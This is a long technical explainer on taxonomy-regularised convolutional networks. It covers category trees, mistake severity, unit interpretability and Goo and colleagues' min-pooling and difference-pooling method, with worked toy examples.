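# Taxonomy-regularised convolutional networks: using category hierarchies to make hidden units interpretable

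## Hidden units, category trees and three senses of matching them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "cheetah" or "bus". Through the 2010s the standard kind was the convolutional neural network, which learns a very large set of numbers, called weights, from labelled photographs. The weights themselves are not labelled, so a person can inspect every one of them and still not know what any given part of the network does.

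Taxonomy regularisation trains a convolutional network using a tree of human categories, in which a cheetah is a felid and a felid is an animal. The training procedure rewards the network for matching the tree as well as for giving correct answers. Some researchers want it to reduce errors or make them less absurd. Others hope that individual hidden units will come to represent categories a person would recognise. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what "matching the tree" means, which can be at least three different things.

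### From pixels to one score per class

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record brightness. A convolutional layer slides small detectors, called filters, over that grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three by three. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges. The products add up to 0 over a patch of even brightness, and to 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, shows where the edges are. The network learns the weights during training.

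A layer holds many filters, often hundreds, so its output is a stack of feature maps. The next layer's filters run over that stack instead of the pixels, and they can combine edges into textures, textures into parts, and so on. A filter and its feature map together make up a hidden unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the units of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Among the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they found matches for 28 classes of object and 25 parts.

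At the top, the network turns its maps into one score per class. The simplest way is global average pooling. The last block of such a network has one channel per class, and each class's score is the average of all the values in its map (*Network in Network (NiN)*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). Researchers at the time were surprised that such a crude step did not harm accuracy. Other designs keep more maps than classes and use another layer of weights to combine their values into scores.

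Scores can be any size, so softmax converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through a case with three classes, cat, chicken and dog. Scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them.

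Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the network did. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The training program computes the loss on a batch of images, moves each weight a little in the direction that would lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

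A regulariser is an extra term in that loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (penalty)

The penalty measures something the designer wants the network to avoid, such as very large weights, and λ sets how much it counts. The penalty has no effect when λ is zero, but if λ is very high, training lowers the penalty at the expense of accuracy. Goo, Kim and colleagues, in *Taxonomy-Regularized Semantic Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), added losses of this kind for groups of related classes and gave each loss a weight below 1. They found that the exact values made little difference as long as the ordinary classification loss had the highest weight.

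In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) use "regulariser" only for a separate penalty term, and they knew of only one earlier method that built such a term from a class hierarchy. Goo and colleagues use the word more broadly, for added layers and losses that push a network towards a taxonomy during training. The broader usage is more convenient because the methods have the same purpose wherever they use the category tree.

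### A tree of categories

A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each class has a more general parent. The categories at the bottom are leaf classes, and everything above them is a superclass. Goo and colleagues introduce their method with three spotted cats, and adding two vehicles to them gives a tree small enough to check by hand:

```
object
├── felid
│   ├── cheetah
│   ├── jaguar
│   └── leopard
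└── vehicle
    ├── bus
    └── train
```

The lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is the most specific category that contains both. For cheetah and jaguar it is felid, which is one step above the leaves and so has height 1. For cheetah and bus it is object, at height 2. The height of the LCA is a rough measure of how far apart two classes are. Trees used in practice are much larger than this one. Bertinetto and colleagues used one of height 13 over 608 everyday classes and another of eight levels over 1,010 classes of living things.

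Cross-entropy does not take into account how categories are related. Suppose two networks classify the same image of a cheetah. Both give cheetah a probability of 0.6, but one gives nearly all the rest to jaguar and the other gives it to bus. Both receive a loss of 0.51, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct category. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that this can be a problem, since a self-driving car that mistakes a person for a tree makes a much more serious error than one that mistakes a lamppost for a tree.

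### Why anyone wants units that match categories

If a hidden unit stood for one category, a person could use it to see what the network had detected in a picture. This is already partly possible in networks trained without a taxonomy. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their scene classifier that responded to airplanes, although "airplane" was not among its 365 labels. On a separate collection of photographs, a threshold on that unit alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

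They then removed units, by setting their output to zero, to see which ones the network used. The four that mattered most for recognising a ski resort detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top twenty it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all the scene classes hardly changed. This is a fairly satisfying explanation of how a network recognises a ski resort, and it depends on the units having names.

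Names also help to expose a network that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised trains by the rails, boats by the water, and horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. The organisers and entrants of a well-known competition had overlooked the watermark for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that the model classified a picture of a sports car as a horse after the researchers added the watermark. The model was an older type of classifier, and a deep network run on the same categories relied on the objects themselves. But the test scores did not reveal the older model's reliance on the watermark, and they would not reveal the same fault in a deep network.

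Suppose someone has labelled a unit in the toy classifier "train". We can check the label by showing the network a photograph of empty track. If the unit fires, it is a rail detector, and the label is wrong. A taxonomy does not prevent this, because as long as rails and trains always appear together in the training photographs, a rail detector reduces the training loss as much as a train detector does.

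Researchers still try to interpret individual units in networks newer than those of the 2010s. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label units automatically. They collect the image patches that activate a unit most, convert them into vectors with a second model that relates pictures to text, average the vectors, and find the closest verbal description. They want engineers to be able to audit a network part by part, as they would an aeroplane. The main difficulty, which they concede, is that several units may duplicate one concept and one unit may respond to several. On the most hopeful reading, taxonomy regularisation would address this difficulty during training instead of labelling the units afterwards.

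### Three things "respects the taxonomy" can mean

In one sense, a network matches the tree if its wrong predictions are near misses, such as jaguar for cheetah. The usual measure is mistake severity, the height of the LCA of the true and predicted classes, averaged over the wrong predictions only. If a network makes ten errors on the toy tree, nine within a family and one across families, its mistake severity is 1.1. With five of each, it would be 1.5. Twenty additional within-family errors would improve the first network's score from 1.1 to about 1.03 while making the network worse, so mistake severity is hard to interpret without accuracy. Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known networks from several years of rapid progress and found that the number of errors had dropped sharply but the mix of mild and severe ones had barely changed.

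Another sense of matching applies to a layer as a whole. The activations of all its units serve as coordinates, so each image is a point in a feature space. This space matches the category tree if pictures of cheetahs lie closer to pictures of jaguars than to pictures of buses.

The last sense is unit alignment, in which a single hidden unit responds only to one human category, at any level of the tree. A unit for felids or a unit for cheetahs would count, but a unit for "cheetahs and buses" would not. A person needs this property to tell from the hidden units what the network has detected.

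It is tempting to assume that these go together. They need not, and the toy tree is enough to show it. Imagine a layer of five units, each either on (1) or off (0), with these responses:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| jaguar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| leopard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| train | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

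The distance between two rows is the number of units on which they differ. Any two cats differ on two units, as do the bus and the train, while any cat and any vehicle differ on three, so the feature space follows the tree exactly. If the output layer assigns the class with the nearest row, noise that flips one unit can only cause a mistake within the same family, because the result lies one step from its own row and at least two from every row in the other family.

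The columns show what each unit fires for. Unit 1 fires for all three cats and the bus, and unit 3 fires for the cheetah, the bus and the train. No column matches any category in the tree, so inspecting the units one at a time would not reveal the categories, even though the network's errors and distances match the tree well.

The converse fails as well. Give each leaf class a unit of its own and every unit is perfectly aligned, but all five classes are then equally far apart, and the cheetah is no nearer to the jaguar than to the bus. (Add a felid unit and a vehicle unit and everything falls into place, with distances of 2 within a family and 4 across.)

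Something close to the five-unit table occurs in real networks. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network design from 2012, and replaced each with a random mixture of all 256. The mixing was a rotation, so it left every distance between points unchanged. The number of distinct concepts that at least one unit detected fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information. When they retrained the upper layers of a similar network on rotated features, it reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% on the originals. They concluded that interpretability needs to be measured separately from how well a network discriminates. It must also be measured separately from any score based on distances in feature space, since a rotation cannot change such a score.

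Even a network with one feature map per class has this problem. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the cheetah map can respond strongly to a jaguar and the network will still classify the image correctly, as long as the jaguar map responds more strongly. For example, if an image of a jaguar scores 5 for cheetah, 8 for jaguar and much lower for the other classes, the network assigns jaguar a probability of about 95%.

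Most published methods target predictions or the feature space. The review by Bertinetto and colleagues groups methods by whether the tree enters through the labels, the loss or the architecture. The two losses they propose are functions of the output probabilities and do not refer to hidden units. Barz and Denzler's method, also in the review, works on the feature space by placing images on a sphere so that distances reflect LCA height. Yet descriptions of taxonomy regularisation often suggest that it produces hidden units a person could name.

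Goo and colleagues are a good example because their method does act on the maps of individual categories, through operations they call min-pooling and difference-pooling. They write that combining the maps of the three cats would capture only feline features, such as the shape of the face and the light brown fur. But the numbers they report are accuracy and a measure of how closely the top guesses cluster around the true class in the tree, which both describe predictions. Their evidence about the maps is a selection of pictures, including moths on which the activation falls on the wing patterns. These pictures are suggestive, but they do not show how many of the maps respond only to their own category.

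## Choosing a taxonomy and checking what the network already encodes

A network trained on flat labels (a list of classes with no tree) still learns much of the tree. Anyone planning to add taxonomy regularisation should measure how much before choosing a tree. Otherwise they will attribute to the regulariser structure that ordinary training already produces.

### What a network learns from flat labels

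The simplest check is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network assigned images of each true class (rows) to each predicted class (columns). When the rows and columns follow the order of a tree, mistakes between related classes form square blocks along the diagonal. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) drew such matrices in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* for networks trained on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Two large blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts, held more than 98% of the errors, and smaller blocks inside them held most of the confusions. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Sorting the classes by WordNet gave the same blocks, even though the networks had not used its hierarchy in training.

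A figure like 98% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. On the toy tree of three cats and two vehicles, random errors would land in the right family 40% of the time, because two of the four wrong answers for a cat are cats and one of the four for a vehicle is a vehicle. With two blocks of roughly similar size, chance is about 50%, so the ImageNet networks were far above it.

Alsallakh and colleagues also followed AlexNet through training. The natural and artefact blocks were visible after one pass over the images, subgroups appeared during the second pass, and by the end most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. To find out which layers were responsible, they trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. Early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the finished network, but separating fine groups required the deeper layers.

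Results for single units were more mixed. The researchers scored each unit for a group by dividing the lower quartile of its responses to images in the group by the upper quartile of its responses to all other images. In GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014, no unit in an early layer distinguished wheeled vehicles, but several in a later layer did. Some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detected a pose that both share. The score can miss this, because up to a quarter of the other images can excite a unit without lowering its score. For the group "devices", the researchers found no unit that clearly separated members from non-members. The four units most relevant to strawberries detected red things, dotted things, bumpy things and roughly triangular natural things. A person could name each of these attributes, but they are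 shared by things in different parts of the tree, and none is a category in it.

The researchers then built the hierarchy into AlexNet. They attached side branches to its convolutional layers, and each branch predicted which group an image belonged to, with three broad groups at the first layer and more at later ones. For each layer, they chose the groups that its features already separated best. They removed the branches after training, so the finished network was no larger than the original. The network's first guess was wrong for 34.33% of images, down from 42.6%, and its top five guesses missed the true class for 13.02%, down from 19.6%.

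Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the hierarchy, but their comparison does not show this. The standard AlexNet had no side branches, and a side branch gives early layers a more direct training signal whatever it predicts, a benefit the researchers also mention. A comparison with a network whose branches predicted groups from a shuffled taxonomy would have separated the two effects.

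### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) offers an explanation for the order of learning. It analyses a network simple enough to solve exactly, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps between them. The network receives an item's name, such as "canary", and learns to output the item's properties, such as "can fly".

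The toy tree works as an example. Suppose all five classes share one property, the cats share a second, the vehicles share a third, and each class has one property of its own. Any class then shares three properties with itself, two with a member of its family and one with a member of the other family:

```
           cheetah  jaguar  leopard  bus  train
cheetah       3       2        2      1     1
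jaguar        2       3        2      1     1
leopard       2       2        3      1     1
bus           1       1        1      3     2
train         1       1        1      2     3
```

A singular value decomposition splits the data into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. A pattern is a set of numbers, one per class. Multiplying a pattern by this table only scales it, and *s* is the square root of the scaling factor. For example, one pattern is the contrast with +1 for cheetah, −1 for jaguar and 0 for the rest. The cheetah row gives 3 − 2 = 1, the jaguar row gives 2 − 3 = −1, and the other rows give 0, so the contrast is unchanged and its strength is 1. The contrast between cats and vehicles becomes 3.35 times as large, so its strength is √3.35 ≈ 1.83.

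In the two-layer network, the correction to each layer is proportional to the weights of the other. Weak patterns therefore start very slowly, and a pattern takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε) to learn, where τ sets the clock and ε is the small strength at which every pattern begins. A network with one layer of weights takes τ ln(*s*/ε), which hardly depends on *s*. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the toy tree gives these times:

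| Pattern | Strength | Time, two layers | Time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all five classes share | 2.94 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| cats against vehicles | 1.83 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| members within a family (three patterns) | 1.00 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The two-layer network learns the families well before their members. Between times 5.4 and 9.2, it has learned the families but cannot yet tell the cats apart, and it assigns the jaguar about a third of the property that belongs only to the cheetah. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. They also prove that the broad-to-fine order holds for any data generated by the branching process they describe. This order can reverse if mid-level categories have opposed properties, in which case the network may learn "bird" before "animal".

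The theory explains how a network can learn strong regularities first, but not where an image classifier finds them, so it does not fully account for what happened in AlexNet. An image classifier with flat labels has to output only the class's own name, so its targets don't include the properties that cats share. Without those properties, every pattern in the toy example has strength 1, and the theory predicts no order of learning. The category tree must then come from similarities among the images, such as cats looking alike, but the theory's solution assumes that similarities among the inputs are negligible.

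The solution also fixes the distances between items in the hidden layer but leaves their rotation arbitrary. In simulations, two networks that started from different small random weights ended with nearly identical similarities between items, but their individual units responded quite differently. So in this model, training normally produces a feature space that follows the tree, but nothing pushes a single unit to represent a category.

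### A newer test on ImageNet

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) found the ImageNet hierarchy by a different method. They sampled 7,500 slightly altered copies of a trained Inception-v1 (also called GoogLeNet) whose overall loss stayed low, and recorded each copy's loss on each of 10,000 images. If the losses on two images rise and fall together across copies, the network probably relies on the same weights for both.

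For every image, they picked the 30 others that correlated with it most strongly, leaving out images of the same class because pairs with the same label can correlate even in an untrained network. These neighbours shared a WordNet ancestor with the image more often than random pairs did. The excess was greatest at middle depths, since nearly everything shares an ancestor close to the root and few classes share one near the leaves. The order of learning also matched the earlier work. Living and non-living things had begun to separate by training step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and many finer groups were distinct by step 3,290.

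How well the similarities match WordNet depends on how far the copies may stray from the trained weights. An image's neighbours tended to share its category when Adam and colleagues held the copies close to those weights, and its colours when they let the copies stray further. The similarities changed little among the tighter settings, so the match does not depend on one exact setting, but the network evidently groups images by colour as well as by category. This recent study used an older network. Sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many rarely active features, allow similar checks on newer vision models such as DINOv2.

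### Trees that people have made

WordNet is the obvious source of a tree for everyday objects, because ImageNet already uses it and every superclass has a name. But Goo and colleagues describe the ImageNet hierarchy as largely imbalanced and overly deep, and they replaced it with a generated tree for their animal experiments. In an imbalanced tree, LCA height is not a consistent measure of similarity, since two classes whose LCA has height 3 may be closely related in a finely divided branch but have little in common in a coarse one. A method that adds a loss at every level also needs each class to have an ancestor at every level. Collapsing any superclass that has only one child, as Alsallakh and colleagues do for display, removes some of the excess depth.

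Some of the faults are in the classes themselves. Alsallakh and colleagues found that about 5% of the 1,000 classes overlap with others in meaning. "Missile" appears twice, in different branches. "Bolete" is a kind of mushroom, yet "bolete" and "mushroom" are separate classes, and "wing" overlaps with "airplane". WordNet also keeps fruit and edible fruit in different branches, which led to frequent confusions between the two groups. A regulariser that follows this tree exactly will push apart images that belong together, so it is worth checking the frequent confusions outside the blocks before training.

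A superclass can also have a perfectly good name and little for a network to learn. Saxe and colleagues give a condition for this in their linear model. Suppose a category has *K*ₒ items that share *K*f properties, out of *N*ₒ items and *N*f properties in all. Each shared property appears with probability *p* inside the category, and properties appear with probability *q* elsewhere. The network learns the category only if

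(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*)) × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f) > 1

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties scores 1.26 and passes, while one with only 30 items scores 0.95 and fails. The condition comes from a model with separate, non-nested categories, so its threshold can't be relied on for a real category tree. It still suggests why a loose group like "devices" might not show up in single units while "birds" does.

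CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, comes with a much simpler tree of 20 groups of five. Every branch has the same size and depth, which makes the tree convenient for experiments, but the equal sizes also separate some similar classes. The bus and the train are in "vehicles 1", while the streetcar is in "vehicles 2" with the rocket and the lawn mower. A network that follows this tree closely has to treat a streetcar as more like a rocket than like a bus.

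Networks that classify living things can use a biological taxonomy. iNaturalist, a collection of photographs by amateur and professional naturalists, labels species and places them in the usual ranks from kingdom down to genus. NABirds has a similar hierarchy for North American birds, with separate classes for the males, females and juveniles of some species. Biological ranks avoid much of WordNet's unevenness, since each species has a genus, a family and an order, and specialists maintain the names. However, these taxonomies group species by descent, so closely related species may not look alike in photographs.

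### Trees built from the network

When no suitable tree exists, or the available one fits badly, a practitioner can build one from the network itself. Goo and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the flat labels.
2. For each class, average the network's response maps over all training images of that class. This gives one long list of numbers per class.
3. Start with every class as its own cluster and repeatedly merge two clusters. Ward linkage chooses the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the classes and their cluster's mean.
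4. Cut the resulting sequence of mergers at a chosen number of clusters. These become the superclasses.
5. Repeat the clustering to add further levels.

In experiments, the best taxonomy depth was about the base-10 logarithm of the number of classes. The experiments used two levels for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and the 205 scenes of Places, and three for 2,266 kinds of animal. This is a rule of thumb from a handful of datasets.

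We can test the procedure on the five-unit layer from the previous section, in which no unit matched any category. Merging two classes adds half their squared distance, which is 1 for two cats or two vehicles and 1.5 for a cat and a vehicle. The first three mergers therefore join the cats and the vehicles into their families, and each adds 1. Joining the two families adds 2.2, so a cut before that merger recovers the toy tree exactly. Recovering a tree this way is therefore not evidence that individual units align with categories.

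A taxonomy can also be built from a network's confusions. *HD-CNN* (2014) describes a network with one classifier for coarse groups and a specialist classifier for each group. It forms the groups by testing an ordinary network on images held out of training, converting the confusion matrix into distances between classes, and clustering the classes that the network often confuses. *Adaptive Hierarchical Decomposition of Large Deep Networks* (2020) applies the same idea in several stages, each dividing the groups from the stage before. Confusions directly show which classes a specialist classifier has to separate, but they are scarce. With an error rate of 42.6% on 50,000 validation images, AlexNet makes about 21,300 errors to cover 999,000 pairs of classes, and a more accurate network would make fewer. Averaged responses give a distance for every pair, including pairs the network never confuses.

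Both approaches produce groups without names. A tree built from the network's features will fit those features, but a person may not recognise its superclasses. This may not matter for accuracy, but it defeats the purpose if the goal is interpretability, because someone who learns that a unit stands for "cluster 7" then has to work out what cluster 7 is. Evaluating a network against a tree made from its own activations is also somewhat circular, since the network will naturally score well. A close fit doesn't guarantee better results either. On CIFAR-100, Goo and colleagues reached their highest single-tree accuracy with the human-made groups.

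Zhang (2016), in *Building and Leveraging Category Hierarchies for Large-scale Image Classification*, tried to get both properties by building trees from both pictures and words. The model scores each possible parent by how well its images and name fit those of the child and its siblings, and it learns separate weights for each level of the tree. Visual similarity had more weight near the leaves, and words had slightly more near the root. This makes sense because sharks and rays look alike, while fish and land animals generally do not. The result is compatible with the early split between natural objects and artefacts in AlexNet, since fish and dogs can both look unlike machines without looking like each other.

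The trees were still far from reliable. Zhang trained the model on two parts of the ImageNet hierarchy and had it build a third from scratch. It scored 0.70 for trees four levels high and 0.43 for trees seven levels high, on a measure that combined the share of predicted "is a" relations that were correct with the share of true ones that the model found. Those results are from 2016, and better language models would probably improve them. The pattern in the weights suggests the more modest approach of keeping the named upper levels of a human tree and using visual similarity to check or regroup the lower ones.

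### Classes that do not fit in one place

A tree gives each class a single parent, but many classes could reasonably have more than one. WordNet, for example, lists a dog under both canines and domestic animals. If both links stay, a dog and a cat share the ancestors "carnivore" and "domestic animal", and the height of their lowest common ancestor depends on which one is used. Most regularisers need the designer to delete one of the links. The *HD-CNN* method instead lets its groups overlap, adding to each group the outside classes that the network often mistakes for members. This suits a system that passes images to specialists, because an image sent to the wrong specialist can still be classified correctly. There is no obvious way to use overlapping groups in a penalty based on tree distance.

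Some properties do not follow the tree. Saxe and colleagues give the example of sex, which links males of distantly related species, and their network learns such a property as a separate pattern across the branches. This matters in practice for NABirds, where a female duck may look more like females of other duck species than like the male of her own, yet the tree places her next to that male.

Grouping animals by descent causes similar trouble on a larger scale. A dolphin looks much more like a shark than like a beaver, but CIFAR-100 puts the dolphin and the beaver in aquatic mammals and the shark in fish. To follow that tree, a network has to give body shape less weight and rely on subtler evidence, such as a horizontal tail fin rather than a vertical one. The fin may not be visible in a photograph 32 pixels wide, and the network may then rely on the background or on memorised examples.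 A unit that responded to every fish-shaped animal would count as misaligned under this tree, even though a person could easily name what it detects.

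## Regularising per-category feature maps with min-pooling and difference-pooling

Goo and colleagues, whose 2016 paper gave taxonomy regularisation its name, chose to apply the category tree to the last stack of feature maps, where each class has its own map. During training, their method computes extra maps for what sibling classes have in common and for what distinguishes each one, and adds a loss for each kind of map. Earlier methods pulled related classes together, pushed them apart, or used a much larger network.

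### Earlier ways of using the tree

In 2013, Srivastava and Salakhutdinov, in *Discriminative Transfer Learning with Tree-based Priors*, applied a tree to the output layer. That layer holds a list of weights for each class, which turns the activity of the last hidden layer into the class's score. Their method gives each superclass a list of weights as well and adds this penalty to the loss:

penalty = (λ₂/2) × Σ ‖class weights − parent's weights‖² + (λ₁/2) × Σ ‖superclass weights‖²

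Here ‖…‖² means the sum of the squares of the entries. The penalty pulls the weights for cheetah, jaguar and leopard towards a shared list of felid weights, which is a slightly shrunken average of the three. Photographs of sibling classes can then help set the weights for a class with few photographs.

On CIFAR-100 with ten training images per class, regularising with the dataset's own 20 groups raised accuracy from 12.81% to 16.29%. With the full 500 images per class, it lowered accuracy from 62.80% to 61.70%. Even in the ten-image experiment, accuracy fell for some classes. It fell by 29 percentage points for the ray, probably because the other fish in its group look very different.

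Srivastava and Salakhutdinov therefore let the training program revise the tree. Every so often, it tries each class under every existing superclass and under a new one, and keeps the position that works best on held-out images. This raised accuracy to 18.52% with ten images per class and 63.15% with 500. The result depended on the starting tree. When the revision began from a random one, the network reached only 61.20% with 500 images per class.

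Orthogonal transfer works in the opposite direction, by penalising a category's classifier for relying on the same features as its ancestors. *Hierarchical Classification via Orthogonal Transfer* (Zhou, Xiao and Wu, 2011) applied this penalty to a tree of text categories with a linear classifier at every node. The word "computer" separates documents about computer science from documents about sport, but it is little help in telling compilers from operating systems, where "parsing" is more useful. The penalty for a node and its ancestor is the absolute value of the dot product of their weights. If felid has weights (1, 0), the penalty is 1 when cheetah has weights (1, 1) and 0 when cheetah has weights (0, 1).

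*HD-CNN* uses a separate specialist for each group of classes, which avoids the conflict between general and specific features but needs much more memory and time. On CIFAR-100, it raised memory use from 188 to 459 megabytes and the time to classify 50 images from 0.04 to 0.28 seconds. Compressing the weights and skipping irrelevant specialists reduced these to 286 megabytes and 0.10 seconds.

Goo and colleagues report that their method adds less than 3% to memory and at most 15% to training time, compared with about 50% and 150% for HD-CNN. However, the HD-CNN percentages match the compressed version's increases at test time, so the comparison of training times is not reliable.

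### The minimum and the difference

The method needs a base network that produces one feature map per leaf class. *Network in Network* already does this, and other designs such as AlexNet need an additional convolutional layer. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Average each leaf map to get a score for the class, apply softmax, and compute the ordinary classification loss.
2. For each superclass, build a map by taking the smallest value among its children's maps at every position. This is min-pooling. In a deeper tree, repeat the step with the superclass maps to get the next level up.
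3. Average each superclass map and compute a loss for choosing the right superclass among those on the same level.
4. Subtract each parent's map from its children's maps. This is difference-pooling.
5. Average each difference map and compute another loss for choosing the right child class.

For a two-level tree, the combined loss is:

total loss = leaf loss + *w*ₘ × superclass loss + *w*d × difference loss

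A deeper tree adds another pair of terms for each extra level. The weights *w*ₘ and *w*d are below 1, so the leaf loss has the most influence. Min-pooling and difference-pooling contain no weights to learn, and the network's answer still comes from the leaf maps. The added layers are therefore purely regularisers, which affect the network only through the gradients they send back during training. (A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a loss changes as a value in the network changes.)

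Suppose that the network sees a picture of a cheetah and that each map has just three positions. The leaf maps might look like this:

| Class | Leaf map | Average | Difference map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | (5, 2, 4) | 3.67 | (1, 0, 3) | 1.33 |
| jaguar | (5, 4, 1) | 3.33 | (1, 2, 0) | 1.00 |
| leopard | (4, 3, 1) | 2.67 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 |
| bus | (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 |
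| train | (1, 0, 2) | 1.00 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 |

The felid map is (4, 2, 1), the smallest cat value at each position, and the vehicle map is (1, 0, 1). All three cat maps respond strongly at the first position, so the felid map does too. Only the cheetah map responds strongly at the third, perhaps to the dark tear mark on a cheetah's face, and most of that response is kept in the cheetah's difference map.

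Max-pooling, which takes the largest value instead, is much more common in convolutional networks, but it would defeat the purpose here. The felid map would become (5, 4, 4), and the last 4 comes from the cheetah alone. This map might still recognise felids well, but subtracting it from the cheetah map gives (0, −2, 0), which loses the tear mark that the difference should isolate. Goo and colleagues make the same argument about spots, which a maximum would mix with the features that all three cats share.

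They also tried a harsher form of subtraction, which sets a child's map to zero wherever the parent's map is active. It performed worse, and they suspect it left too little activity in the maps.

Taking the minimum requires siblings to respond in the same place, which matters when choosing a tree. If the cat maps were (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9), each would average 3, yet the felid map would be zero everywhere.

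If a superclass has only one child, its map is identical to the child's, so the child's difference map is zero for every picture and the difference loss provides no training signal for that class. Large superclasses also start at a disadvantage, because the minimum of fifty maps is usually lower than the minimum of five. CIFAR-100's equal-sized superclasses avoid both problems, but those in WordNet and automatically built trees may not.

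### Subtraction does not change the odds between siblings

It would be natural to think that removing the common felid features makes the cheetah easier to tell from the jaguar. Goo and colleagues describe the operation in roughly this way. But the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, and siblings have the same parent, so the parent's score cancels:

(cheetah − felid) − (jaguar − felid) = cheetah − jaguar

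Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so subtraction leaves the odds between siblings unchanged. In the example, the leaf maps give the cheetah a probability of 0.45 and the jaguar 0.32, while the difference maps give them 0.35 and 0.25. The cheetah is 1.4 times as likely as the jaguar in both cases.

Subtraction does change the comparison between families. The felid map averages 2.33 and the vehicle map 0.67, so subtraction removes more from the cats than from the vehicles, and the probability of "bus" rises from 0.03 to 0.13. A network that used the difference maps for its final answer would rank siblings as before but would be worse at separating this cheetah from a bus.

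Any help with siblings must therefore come from what the added losses do to the network during training.

### How the added losses train the maps

With softmax and cross-entropy, training raises the true class's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other class's score in proportion to that other class's probability. If a cheetah image gets probabilities of 0.45 for cheetah, 0.32 for jaguar and 0.17 for leopard, the leaf loss pushes the cheetah score up by 0.55, the jaguar score down by 0.32 and the leopard score down by 0.17. Because each score is the average of its map, every position in that map receives the same push.

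The superclass loss is more selective. The network assigns felid a probability of 0.84 over vehicle, so this loss pushes the felid score up by 0.16. At each position, the felid map copies the lowest cat map, so only that map receives the push there.

The difference loss pushes the cheetah map up by 0.65, the jaguar map down by 0.25 and the leopard map down by 0.13. Because the felid map enters all three differences with a minus sign, the loss also pushes the lowest map at each position down by a further 0.26, which cancels the sum of the other three pushes. The table below shows all the pushes, without the loss weights or the factor of one third from averaging. The jaguar and leopard maps tie for lowest at the third position, and the table treats the jaguar map as the lower.

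| Map | Leaf loss | Superclass loss | Difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah | +0.55, +0.55, +0.55 | 0, +0.16, 0 | +0.65, +0.38, +0.65 |
| jaguar | −0.32, −0.32, −0.32 | 0, 0, +0.16 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.51 |
| leopard | −0.17, −0.17, −0.17 | +0.16, 0, 0 | −0.39, −0.13, −0.13 |

At each position, the gradients of the difference loss with respect to the sibling maps always sum to zero, apart from rounding, because if every cat map rises by the same amount, the felid map rises with them and no difference map changes. The difference loss therefore cannot strengthen or weaken what the siblings share, and only moves activity from one sibling to another.

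It also depends on location, unlike the leaf loss. The cheetah map receives a push of 0.65 at the positions where it is already higher than the lowest sibling, but only 0.38 at the second position, where it is the lowest. Because the same filter produces the whole map, the parts of the picture where the siblings' maps already differ in the right direction have more influence on that filter. This could plausibly make the tear mark more important than the fur.

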